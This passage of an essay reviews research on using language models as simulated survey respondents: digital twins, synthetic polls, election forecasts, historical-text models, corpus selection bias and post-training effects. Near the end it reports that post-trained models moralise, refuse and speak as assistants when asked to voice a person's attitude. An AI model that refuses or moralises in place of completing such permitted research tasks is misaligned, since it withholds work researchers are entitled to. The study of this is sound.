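Bisbee and colleagues then used regressions to estimate how each trait relates to the ratings when the other traits are held constant. In 48% of cases, the simulated data gave a significantly different coefficient from the human data. The sign was reversed in 32% of those, or about 15% of all the relationships. A researcher relying on the simulated data might have concluded, for instance, that older people feel warmer towards a group when they actually feel colder.

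Missing variation also misleads anyone who uses simulated data to plan a survey. To detect a change in an average, a researcher needs roughly this many people:

n ≈ (1.96 + 2.33)² × (standard deviation / change)²

The two numbers in the first bracket correspond to a 5% significance level and a 99% chance of detecting the change. In the ANES, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party had grown by 7.8 points since 2012, with a standard deviation of 31.4, so n is about 300. In the ChatGPT data, the change was 12.5 points and the standard deviation was 16.1, so Bisbee and colleagues calculated that 33 people would be enough. A researcher who surveyed 33 real people would detect the 7.8-point change less than a third of the time.

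The results were also hard to reproduce, since the same prompt gave different answers in April and July 2023 because OpenAI had updated the model in between. Bisbee and colleagues used chatbots, whereas Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, which had not been trained further as a chatbot, so the two studies differ in their models as well as their questions. Even so, a model can predict votes well and still give poor estimates of how warmly people feel about immigrants.

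### Groups that sound alike

The variation in a set of answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

Simulations tend to lose the variation in a group's answers. Thirty-four-year-old teachers in Kisumu disagree about divorce, but a model that gives the typical answer every time makes them look unanimous. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, jokes that models assume all blogging computer science professors in their forties give the same answers. He also asks whether the model or the question is at fault. A few demographic traits don't determine a person's opinion, so a model prompted with only those traits should give a spread of answers.

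*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models' answers varied less than those of real group members. They were also often closer to what outsiders imagine a group's members would say than to what the members said. A likely reason is that people rarely state their identity when they write. For example, text that mentions blindness is often by sighted people, so a prompt that begins "you are a blind person" may lead the model to draw on their writing. Wang and colleagues also object on ethical grounds to replacing participants from groups that others have long spoken for.

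A model can get the national total right and still get the differences between groups wrong. In the Kenyan example, 20% of people in towns and 40% in the countryside disapproved of divorce. A model that gave 30% for both groups would produce the correct national figure, and so would one that gave 5% and 55%. The second model would be off by 15 points for each group, compared with 10 points for the first, which shows no difference between them.

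Current models often fail this comparison. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven topics from health and employment to politics and values. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

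Ratto's results also make a simple correction unlikely to work. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and compressed them on others, so doubling or halving every gap would improve some estimates and worsen others. The models also rarely reproduced which groups differ most, and they erased differences in experiences such as access to services. Sometimes two models misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

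Simulated respondents may also fail to reproduce how people's beliefs go together. When many beliefs are correlated, as when people who oppose abortion also tend to oppose divorce, a few underlying dimensions explain much of the variation in answers. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) measured how much the largest dimension explains, comparing 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on 52 attitudes. It found that simulated respondents got this structure wrong, which is a problem for anyone using a silicon sample to learn which attitudes predict which others.

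### Digital twins

Argyle and colleagues expected the simulated totals to match the real ones because random errors about individuals would largely cancel. They did not claim to simulate particular people. Digital twins are more ambitious, since each is supposed to answer as one real person would.

The best-known favourable result comes from Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The twins then answered questions from the General Social Survey, which the real people answered twice, two weeks apart. Park and colleagues allowed for people's own inconsistency:

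normalised accuracy = twin's agreement with the person / person's agreement with their own earlier answers

A twin's score is the share of a person's answers it matches, divided by the share the person repeats two weeks later. If the twin matches 68% and the person repeats 80%, the score is 0.85, which was also the study's average. Twins given only demographic traits scored 0.71, so the interviews helped considerably.

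*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), from a team at Columbia Business School that includes Olivier Toubia, tested twins on a much wider range of tasks, covering 164 outcomes across 19 studies. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they imitated was only 0.20. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the work, each of the 1,784 participants had supplied about 128,000 characters of answers, including personality measures, cognitive tests and financial decisions. The team gave these answers to GPT-4.1 and compared the resulting twins with simpler versions.

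| Information about the person | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | not given |
| Random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | not given |

Little of the 0.748 accuracy comes from personal information. The prompt with no personal information achieves almost 90% of the gain over random answers, and replacing 14 facts with the full record adds only 0.002. A model can score well on accuracy by giving everyone a middling answer, since that is close to what most people say. Correlation measures whether the twin of a more trusting person also gives more trusting answers. The full record does improve correlation, but the twins still account for only about 4% of the variation between people, compared with 2% for demographic facts alone.

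The team found several consistent distortions. Personal details tended to push a twin's answers towards a demographic stereotype, and the answers reflected too little of what makes an individual distinctive. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political and religious views. They were more likely than people to say that others can be trusted, and to accept hiring by algorithm and targeted advertising. They also avoided logical errors that their human counterparts made, except when a task resembled a classic experiment that could have been in the model's training data.

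It isn't clear why Park and colleagues got so much better results. An interview may reveal more than a questionnaire, even a very long one. The two scores also measure different things, because a twin can agree with someone on many survey items just by choosing popular answers. The gain from 0.71 to 0.85 shows that the interviews contained useful information about attitudes, but not that the same twin could predict how the person it models would respond to fake news or a job application, two of the tasks in the Columbia study.

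### Tests by polling organisations

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared digital twins with Pew's panel of American adults. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same report, found that the simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

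These two errors could have the same cause. If every simulated Republican gives the typical Republican answer, Republicans will look unanimous and much further from Democrats than they are. Recht asks why anyone should assume that Pew's online panel is right where it disagrees with the twins. That is a reasonable question about small differences, since panels have errors too, but ordinary survey error seems unlikely to explain why so many opinions look nearly universal among the twins.

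The polling firm Verasight has run a series of similar tests. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulated respondents failing, though it has also reported cases where they work. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), which reports the first test, found average errors of between 4 and 23 percentage points, depending on the model. The average error for demographic groups was 8 points. Errors were larger on questions about matters outside the model's training data.

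The simulations' accuracy has depended on the subject of the question throughout the series. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the simulation missed Donald Trump's approval rating by only about 4 points but did badly on questions that pollsters ask less often. For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff invited other researchers to submit questions, then put them to 2,000 American adults and a matched sample of simulated respondents. The simulation failed to reproduce the human answers on both political and non-political questions.

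Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the firm's later attempt to build the strongest simulation it could. This version recovered the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but it still failed systematically on almost everything else and on breakdowns by group. Pollsters ask those prominent questions constantly, and supporters of the same party mostly agree on the answers, so success there is weak evidence that the method would work for a rarely polled attitude such as Kenyans' views of divorce.

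Elections offer a fairer test, because the model cannot have read the result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races. For each state, the firm drew 1,000 invented voters from a detailed population model, obtained their voting probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6, and froze the forecast five weeks before the election. It measured errors in the margin between the two main parties, so a forecast of 52 to 48 in a tied race is off by 4 points. It summarised the errors with the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight:

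RMSE = √(average of the squared errors)

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same date |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls did slightly better on every measure. Subtracting each method's average lean from its errors would leave an RMSE of roughly 6 points for the simulation and 5 for the polls, but nobody knew those leans in advance. Fourteen races in a single year are too few to show which method is generally better. The simulation also supplemented human surveys rather than replacing them, because Verasight had matched its simulated voters to the 2024 results and to Pew's figures on party identification.

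The simulated voters got the direction of most demographic differences right when compared with CNN Voter Poll estimates for the same groups, with a correlation of 0.79. But they understated the size of those differences, the opposite of what Pew found. The scoring method may partly explain the contrast. If a model gives people in one group a 60% chance of choosing an answer and people in another a 40% chance, using the probabilities gives a gap of 20 points, while counting only each person's more likely answer gives a gap of 100. Errors were largest for young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 had also been weakest on pure independents.

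### Predicting the results of experiments

The most favourable evidence concerns experiments and comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). A 2024 version of the paper covered 70 American survey experiments that had measured 476 effects, such as how much a message changes people's support for a policy. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate participants who saw each version of the materials, then compared the average answers. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain the success.

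In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Eva Vivalt took similar precautions. She started from plans that researchers had registered publicly before reporting their results. Of 100 candidate records, 39 papers met her conditions on when the results first appeared and how detailed the plan was. Thirty-seven of these used some form of random assignment. She also looked closely at papers where many forecasts were exactly or almost exactly right, since a model that had seen the results could produce such matches. Recht, who is otherwise sceptical of silicon samples, calls the forecasts' accuracy surprising.

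These results may seem hard to square with the failures in surveys, but an experiment is in one respect an easier target. Suppose 30% of Kenyans find divorce unacceptable, and the figure falls to 24% among those who read an article about violent marriages. A model that put the two figures at 45% and 39% would be badly wrong about Kenyan opinion and exactly right about the article. If e is the model's error and is the same in both groups, it cancels:

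(24 + e) − (30 + e) = −6

The cancellation fails if the article affects simulated readers differently from real ones. This could easily happen because digital twins reason more carefully than people. A high correlation across experiments doesn't rule it out. If every predicted effect were twice the true size, the correlation would still be perfect, but a charity that relied on the predictions would expect its article to change twice as many minds as it actually would.

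### Prediction and measurement

Recht separates forecasts from measurements. A forecast concerns a quantity nobody has observed yet, such as a ballot count, and anyone can check it later. Forecasters don't have to talk to voters. Many experts predict elections from economic growth and presidential approval, and pollsters themselves use models to adjust for people who don't respond. A measurement must be tied to something that already exists, and Recht doubts that "public opinion" is as definite as a ballot count, even when pollsters measure it with interviews. In his view, models are excellent at prediction, and academics mostly disagree about measurement and what the simulated people represent.

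This distinction explains much of the apparent conflict. A model can rank the effects of persuasive messages without accurately simulating the population, just as an experienced campaigner can. The experiments studied by Ashokkumar and colleagues and by Vivalt therefore don't show that simulated respondents could replace a survey of attitudes. The forecasts of those experiments also weren't necessarily lucky just because the results for demographic groups were poor. In its report on digital twins, Verasight likewise calls simulated samples "predictions, not measurements of public opinion".

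But the distinction doesn't excuse all the failures. The Senate forecasts predicted ballot counts, and they were less accurate than polls. If each simulated survey is treated as a prediction of what a real survey would find, Ratto's three models were also less accurate than the survey average. Models seem to predict some things well, including average effects in experiments and opinions that pollsters ask about constantly. They are much less reliable for the views of particular groups, which is the detail that silicon samples were supposed to provide.

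The difference between predicting and measuring matters most when opinion changes unexpectedly. Pew's interviewers recorded that disapproval of divorce fell in Kenya and rose in India without having to foresee either change. Simulated Kenyans and Indians could show these changes only if the model's training text, the biographies or later human data contained signs of them.

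## Whose writing does a model measure?

Nobody collects a model's training text as a sample of Kenyans or any other population, so whether a person's view gets into the data may depend on what the view is. Statisticians call this a selection problem.

Suppose half of a population approves of divorce, and those who disapprove write four times as much about it. For every page by someone who approves there are four by people who don't, so only 20% of the pages approve. If p is the share of people who approve and k is how many times as much each disapprover writes, then:

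approval in the text = p / (p + k × (1 − p))

With p = 0.5 and k = 4, this is 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.2. Collecting a thousand times as many pages would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error. A researcher who knew k could work backwards to p, but k is usually unknown. If 20% of pages express approval, p is 20% when both sides write the same amount, 50% when k is 4 and 71% when k is 10.

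Differences in how much people write can also distort trends. If approval rose from 50% to 60% and disapprovers kept writing four times as much as approvers (k = 4), approval in the text would rise from 20% to 27%. If approval stayed at 50% but disapprovers lost interest and wrote only twice as much as approvers, approval in the text would rise from 20% to 33%.

Pollsters have a selection problem too, since some people rarely answer surveys, but they ask respondents about their age, sex and schooling. If graduates are 30% of adults and 60% of respondents, the pollster can count each graduate's answer as half an answer and everyone else's as 1.75. Few web pages record who wrote them, so a researcher usually can't make the same correction. Even knowing who wrote every page would help only partly, because weighting by schooling assumes that graduates who write about divorce think like graduates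 who don't. In the example, the people who write most differ from others in the opinion being measured. Prompting a model with survey biographies, as Argyle and colleagues did, has the same limit, because a simulated farmer's answers still come from text that few farmers wrote.

### Who writes, and in which language

A small share of people write most of what appears online. Pew found in 2019 that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of tweets by American adults. Age, class and sex affect both who writes online and what people value.

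Differences between languages are even larger. Developers rarely publish the exact mix of languages in their training data, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 says only that most of the data was English. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) used 2024 figures for each language's share of websites as a stand-in for its share of training data.

| Language | Share of websites | Native speakers as a share of world population |
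|---|---|---|
| English | 49.7% | 4.7% |
| Spanish | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| German | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| Mandarin | 1.2% | 11.6% |
| Hindi | 0.04% | 4.3% |
| Swahili | 0.0015% | 0.07% |
| Hausa | 0.0001% | 0.7% |

In one study, GPT-4o was given 94 questions from the World Values Survey in 21 languages, each paired with one country, and told to answer as a citizen of that country. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least half of that average. The error rate was more than five times higher for the languages with the fewest websites than for those with the most. The logarithm of the number of websites accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates between languages, compared with 72% for the older GPT-4-turbo.

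The definition of an error probably exaggerates the gap, because it judges a model's miss relative to the country's average. Suppose Zimbabweans average 2 on the ten-point scale for whether divorce is justifiable and Germans average 8. A model that answers 3 for Zimbabwe makes an error, because it is off by half of 2. A model that answers 5 for Germany doesn't, although it is off by three points instead of one. A miss of the same size is therefore more likely to count as an error for countries where most people condemn something. This could explain part of the gap on ethical values, one of three topics on which models did clearly worse for languages with few websites. Countries with few websites also tend to be poorer and culturally further from the United States, so a shortage of text may not be the only cause.

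The model made fewer errors for Swahili and Hindi than their share of websites would predict. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that this is because many Kenyans and Indians use English, which would mean that the model learned about Kenya largely from English text. That text would help a researcher study Kenyan attitudes to divorce, but Kenyans who publish in English are likely to have had more schooling than those who don't, and may well be more tolerant of divorce.

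Many languages also span several countries. A Spanish web page could come from Madrid, Lima or Los Angeles, and much Swahili text comes from Tanzania. When Kazemi and colleagues removed English, Spanish and Portuguese from the comparison, the link between websites and accuracy weakened. They suggest that countries sharing a large language benefit from text written elsewhere. If so, a model can be fairly accurate about one of these countries even if it doesn't separate that country's writing from the others', but the shared text helps little where the countries disagree.

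### What gets published and kept

Governments decide some of what people can publish. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence through Chinese text, starting with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers or chosen for an official app. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text taken from the web, for documents that shared long sequences of words with those articles.

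More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, about 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would leave most of the copied text in.

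To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its corpus, extra training on one of three sets of documents: articles scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, and the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time.

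They also compared 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Commercial chatbots described a country's government more favourably in that country's language where the state controlled the media more tightly. The result is only a correlation, but together with the training experiment it is good evidence that state media affects the models. The evidence concerns politics, and governments may interfere less with what people write about topics such as divorce.

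Censorship also complicates the Japanese embeddings, whose scores for work and politics changed direction in 1945. Sakai and colleagues note that the amount of text fell sharply that year, probably because of the war and then censorship under the Occupation. Comparing scores from before and after 1945 therefore means comparing writing that passed different censors. The library's data also covers only out-of-copyright works and omits any word sequence that appears fewer than four times in the collection.

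Google Books, the source for many studies of American stereotypes, is skewed in another way. In *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (2015), Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds point out that it works like a library with one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a monograph few people read. Scientific and other professional texts also took up a growing share of the collection over the twentieth century. Of the English collections they examined, only the second version of the fiction collection was not heavily affected by these texts.

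A change in the mix of books can look like a change in attitudes. If sociologists publish more studies of divorce, the word "divorce" will move closer to "rate", "sample" and "variable" and further from "shame" and "sin", even if novelists and preachers write about it exactly as before. Restricting the analysis to fiction avoids this, but novelists are a small and unusual group.

Developers discard much of the text they collect, and this filtering also affects whose writing a model learns from. In 2022 Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI had used to pick "high-quality" pages for GPT-3 and applied it to American high-school newspapers. It favoured newspapers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. The filter had no information about the schools, but it was built to select writing that resembled books, Wikipedia and similar sources,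 and such writing was more common in those schools' newspapers.

### What people leave unsaid

Text would give a distorted picture even if everyone wrote the same amount and nobody filtered the result, because people leave out what readers already know. Gordon and Van Durme called this reporting bias in 2013. In a very large collection of web text, they found "murdered" several times as often as "blinked", although people blink thousands of times a day and very few ever commit murder.

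People may rarely write about values they all share, just as they rarely write about blinking. In a village where everyone thinks divorce is shameful, nobody needs to write an article arguing that it is. Articles about it come from places where people disagree, or from someone who left the village.

This distorts some measurements more than others. Counting the texts that say murder is wrong would badly underestimate how many people think so. But earlier studies of word embeddings and moral directions found that both do best on uncontroversial cases like this one. Writers who never state that murder is wrong still use "murder" near "brutal" and "victim", so word associations can reflect a consensus that the texts never state.

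Kazemi and colleagues expected GPT-4o to be more accurate on questions that divide people, because people argue about such questions online. They measured division by how widely the survey answers were spread, and found almost no relation between that spread and the model's error rate. This suggests that more online debate does not make a model much better at estimating the average view. The evidence is weak, though, because people can disagree about a question without discussing it online.

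### Choosing the text

If the web is a poor sample of the population, a researcher can instead train a model on text from the people she wants to study. In *CommunityLM* (2022), Jiang and colleagues further trained one copy of GPT-2 on tweets by committed Democrats and another on tweets by committed Republicans. They had each copy complete sentences about politicians and social groups, then scored how positive the completions were. They compared these scores with a 2020 American National Election Studies survey that had asked people how warmly they felt towards the same politicians and groups.

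The models were usually right about which party felt warmer. This is easier than estimating how warm the feelings were, especially when the feelings are about politicians, since partisans mostly like their own side's. The researchers also knew which community had written each tweet, which removed a large source of error. But they had chosen clearly partisan users, and most supporters of either party are not committed enough to show it on Twitter, so the Republican model describes only Republicans who tweet about politics.

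In *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023), Chu and colleagues trained models on the online news, television and radio that people consume. Models trained on particular outlets predicted how those outlets' audiences had answered American surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The predictions were more accurate for people who followed the news closely.

This method partly addresses the problem of people who don't write, because they may still watch the evening news. But the model learns from journalists and presenters, so the method relies on audiences agreeing with them. It provides the least information about people who avoid the news. A Kenyan version could use local-language radio, which reaches many people who publish nothing, although someone would first have to record and transcribe the broadcasts.

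A researcher can also choose text by date. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) tested whether American divisions over COVID-19 were predictable before the pandemic. The researchers used a version of GPT-3 whose training text ended in 2019 and had it answer questions about the pandemic as a liberal and as a conservative. The simulated answers differed in the same direction as those of real liberals and conservatives in 84% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

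The model's training text could not have covered lockdowns or mask rules, so the model must have extended older arguments about freedom, safety and trust in institutions to a new subject. This is some of the best evidence that a corpus contains attitudes and not just published poll results. The test covers only the direction of the difference between two groups that argue in public constantly. It doesn't show that the model could predict how many conservatives would refuse a vaccine, or what people with no strong politics would think.

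### Models trained only on old text

Choosing text by date is most attractive for periods before opinion polls. In 2024, Varnum and colleagues proposed that behavioural scientists could use models trained on historical writing as stand-ins for people who are no longer alive. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 doesn't work as well, because its training text includes what happened next. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare such a model in *History LLMs* to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot forget the war that followed.

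Göttlich and colleagues developed Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch only on text from before a given date. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models for Polish from before 1918, the Ranke models have 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. They were trained on 80 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and their cutoffs run from 1913 to 1946. Göttlich and colleagues say that such models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of their period more reliably than modern models prompted to do so. No opinion polls exist to check this for 1913, but a model with a 1946 cutoff could be compared with the early Gallup polls, which began in the 1930s.

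Two larger English models followed in 2026. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens, 97.7% of them from books in Harvard's library. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. TypewriterLM's answers about marriage, for example, largely reflect the books that Harvard's librarians acquired and kept, mostly from American and British publishers. Talkie's sources are broader, but few domestic servants or farm labourers wrote much that survives in print.

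Keeping later text out of the training data is hard. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM could describe the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library catalogues often date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes of journals founded before 1913 had passed the filter. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. TypewriterLM showed such knowledge for at most 0.6% of the later events tested, and these leaks are easy to recognise. Luo and colleagues warn that leaked social values would be much harder to detect, since they are not tied to a date.

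The most thorough test of how well models represent a period, *Chronologic* (2026), uses writing as its benchmark instead of polls. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues wrote 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an encyclopedia of 1897 or a nationalist historian in 1920s India, because people of the same period disagreed. One question is about how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A colonial commission credited Macaulay in 1882, but the nationalist historian, writing in 1922, credited Indians, so a model that gave one "Indian view of the period" would misrepresent both.

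In one version of the test, the researchers compared the probability each model assigned to the authentic passage with the probabilities it assigned to three to seven wrong ones. Talkie did best, but on the questions that required writing in a particular voice, it rated the authentic passage most probable only about 25% of the time, not far above guessing. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model is yet good enough for a researcher to vary the date or social setting and treat the resulting changes in probability as evidence about the past.

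In the other version, the models wrote their own answers. Modern commercial models did far better than Talkie's chat version, which scored 33 on writing tasks. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 71, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. The modern models imitated the style of a decade closely but exaggerated whatever seems quaint today, with too many "thees" and "thous" and overly pious women. Such a model will probably also overstate how strict Victorians were about divorce, much as another model overstated Russian disapproval of sex outside marriage.

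*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking a model's attitudes against public opinion. The researchers turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, for example about a married woman taking a job when her husband could support her. They had Talkie complete each sentence 25 times and used its most common verdict. Gallup results, first collected between 1936 and 1969, were available for eight of the questions, and Talkie's verdict matched the majority on five.

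Tossing a coin for each question would do at least that well 36% of the time, so this is hardly evidence that Talkie's answers reflect what people thought. It isn't good evidence that the answers are wrong either, because the polls came after Talkie's text was written and opinion may have changed in between. Yakura and colleagues say the model doesn't establish what people of the period believed. Even so, a session of about 20 minutes with Talkie lowered 121 participants' average rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. Among participants who used a modern chatbot, the average fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

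All of these models inherit the gaps in the written record. Göttlich and colleagues describe a workshop talk in which a researcher named Ahmad argued that the models depend on which archives survived and were digitised, and on which languages dominated. Underwood and colleagues write that published writing disproportionately reflects the experience of elites, so a test based on it, such as *Chronologic*, can't show whether a model represents people picked at random from the streets in 1850.

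### When models write the corpus

Since chatbots became popular, a growing amount of new text has come from language models. A corpus collected now therefore partly measures older models. If a is the share of text that AI wrote:

disapproval in the corpus = (1 − a) × disapproval in human writing + a × disapproval in AI writing

Suppose disapproval of divorce in human writing falls from 60% to 40%, while models trained on the old text write half of the new text and still express 60% disapproval. The new corpus then shows 50%. If the next models learn that figure and again write half the text, the following corpus shows 45%. The measurement gets closer to the human figure with each generation but lags behind it. The result is worse if post-training makes assistants express, say, 10% disapproval regardless of their corpus. The corpus then stays at 25% in every later generation instead of approaching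 the human figure.

AI can also change who writes the most. In the example at the start of this section, disapprovers wrote four times as much as approvers. A small campaign with a chatbot could publish hundreds of times as much as everyone else, and it might not intend to influence future models. Waight and colleagues think China's effect on models has so far been unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to influence them deliberately.

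Training on old text only partly protects a model from modern influence. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserted modern facts, so they used older software that makes more spelling mistakes. They also used Anthropic's Claude to train Talkie's chat version, both to judge its answers and to converse with it. They say this inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period, and an earlier, smaller version spoke in numbered lists after this training.

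Developers could try to detect AI-written text and remove it. Underwood and colleagues trained a classifier to tell authentic historical prose from machine imitations. On a scale where 100 means indistinguishable from authentic text, most commercial models scored below 30, but a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on period writing scored 88. Such a filter would remove obvious AI text and keep the most convincing imitations. Developers would also have to decide what to do with a letter that a Kenyan reader drafted and a chatbot rewrote, which may express the reader's opinion in the chatbot's words.

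A researcher can avoid most of these problems by using only text written before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But such a corpus becomes more out of date every year, and it would not reflect any change in Kenyan views of divorce between then and Pew's 2025 survey.

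## What does post-training do to the values a model expresses?

A chatbot could give misleading answers about Kenyans even if its corpus represented them perfectly, because post-training teaches it to behave as its developer wants. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The developer first trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses. Some of these examples teach the model to refuse offensive or unsafe requests. People then compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

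None of these steps checks the answers against the corpus. If most Kenyan texts about divorce condemn it but raters prefer a tolerant answer, the training favours the tolerant answer. In a common form of this training, the developer maximises the reward that answers earn but penalises the model for straying from its earlier probabilities. If the training works perfectly, the result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r / β)

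Here r is the reward for an answer, β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means "is proportional to", since the new probabilities must be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a base model calls divorce unacceptable 60% of the time if it is trained on text from 2013, and 30% of the time if it is trained on text from 2025. If the reward gives the tolerant answer ten times the weight of the other, the chatbots disapprove 13% and 4% of the time. If it gives the tolerant answer 1,000 times the weight, they disapprove 0.15% and 0.04% of the time. A thousand runs would then produce one or two disapproving answers on average from the 2013 chatbot and fewer than one from the 2025 chatbot, so a researcher would probably miss a very large change in the corpus.

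A researcher could correct for this weight only if she knew it, just as she would need to know how much more some people write than others to correct for that. The weight differs from question to question, and developers don't publish it.

These preferences come from raters and, for some models, also from developers who write down the values they want. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, Anthropic says it wants a model that is honest, thoughtful and "caring about the world". In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) points out that particular groups of people write such documents, so a model trained on one may reflect its writers' culture.

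### Comparisons of base and post-trained models

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 Pew questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, another developer. They compared each model's probabilities with the answers of Americans in 60 demographic groups:

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of answer options, and W is the average number of steps answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If people split evenly between the first two of four options and a model always picks the second, W is 0.5. The alignment is then 0.83, even though the model makes a serious error by never picking the option that half the people chose.

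The table compares an OpenAI base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, which the company had trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was slightly closer to poorer people than to richer ones. Among the groups in the table, the post-trained model was closer to liberals and the rich, but it was further than the base model from every group, including liberals. It usually gave one option a probability above 0.99, while people within any group disagree with each other. For example, it put approval of Joe Biden above 99%, which exaggerates his approval even among Democrats.

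The opinions of OpenAI's post-trained models roughly matched the profile of raters the company had described in an earlier paper. Many of those raters were young and had degrees, and almost none were over 65, an age group that all nine models represented poorly. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this match doesn't prove the raters caused the shift, since OpenAI had not disclosed the data or raters behind its commercial models. AI21's post-trained model stayed close to the base models, so the effect of post-training seems to depend on how the developer does it.

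These models are old, and davinci and text-davinci-003 differ in more than post-training. Lyman and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using the base and post-trained versions of six open models. They wrote 450 prompts about a person's attitude to some group, such as a Muslim's dislike of atheists, and had the models supply the person's opinion.

The base versions moralised in about 1% of their answers and refused 2% of the time. The post-trained versions moralised in about 40% of their answers to the same prompts and spoke as an AI assistant in two-thirds. When they were instructed not to do either, they spoke as an assistant in only about a quarter of answers, but refused more often. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative about the group. Only about 9% of the post-trained models' answers were negative, even with the instruction.

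A simulated Kenyan whose biography says she disapproves of divorce might therefore express a milder view than the biography states. It is also hard to predict which topics post-training will affect. Some of the largest gaps between base and post-trained models concerned people with a particular favourite colour, but both kinds of model gave opinions about political parties almost equally often.

Lyman and colleagues also repeated the task in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 describe Democrats and Republicans in four words. The base models' words were more negative than those of 1,322 real Americans, and the post-trained models' words were more positive. Post-training brought the models closer to people in how often they mentioned social groups, but further away in how often they used extreme words. Both the real people and the base models described Republicans more harshly than Democrats,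 and post-training greatly reduced this difference in the models. That may be desirable in a product, but it makes the models less accurate about this difference in American opinion.

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, by Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), found a similar contrast on a larger scale. They had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, as people tend to, but only some of the post-trained models did.

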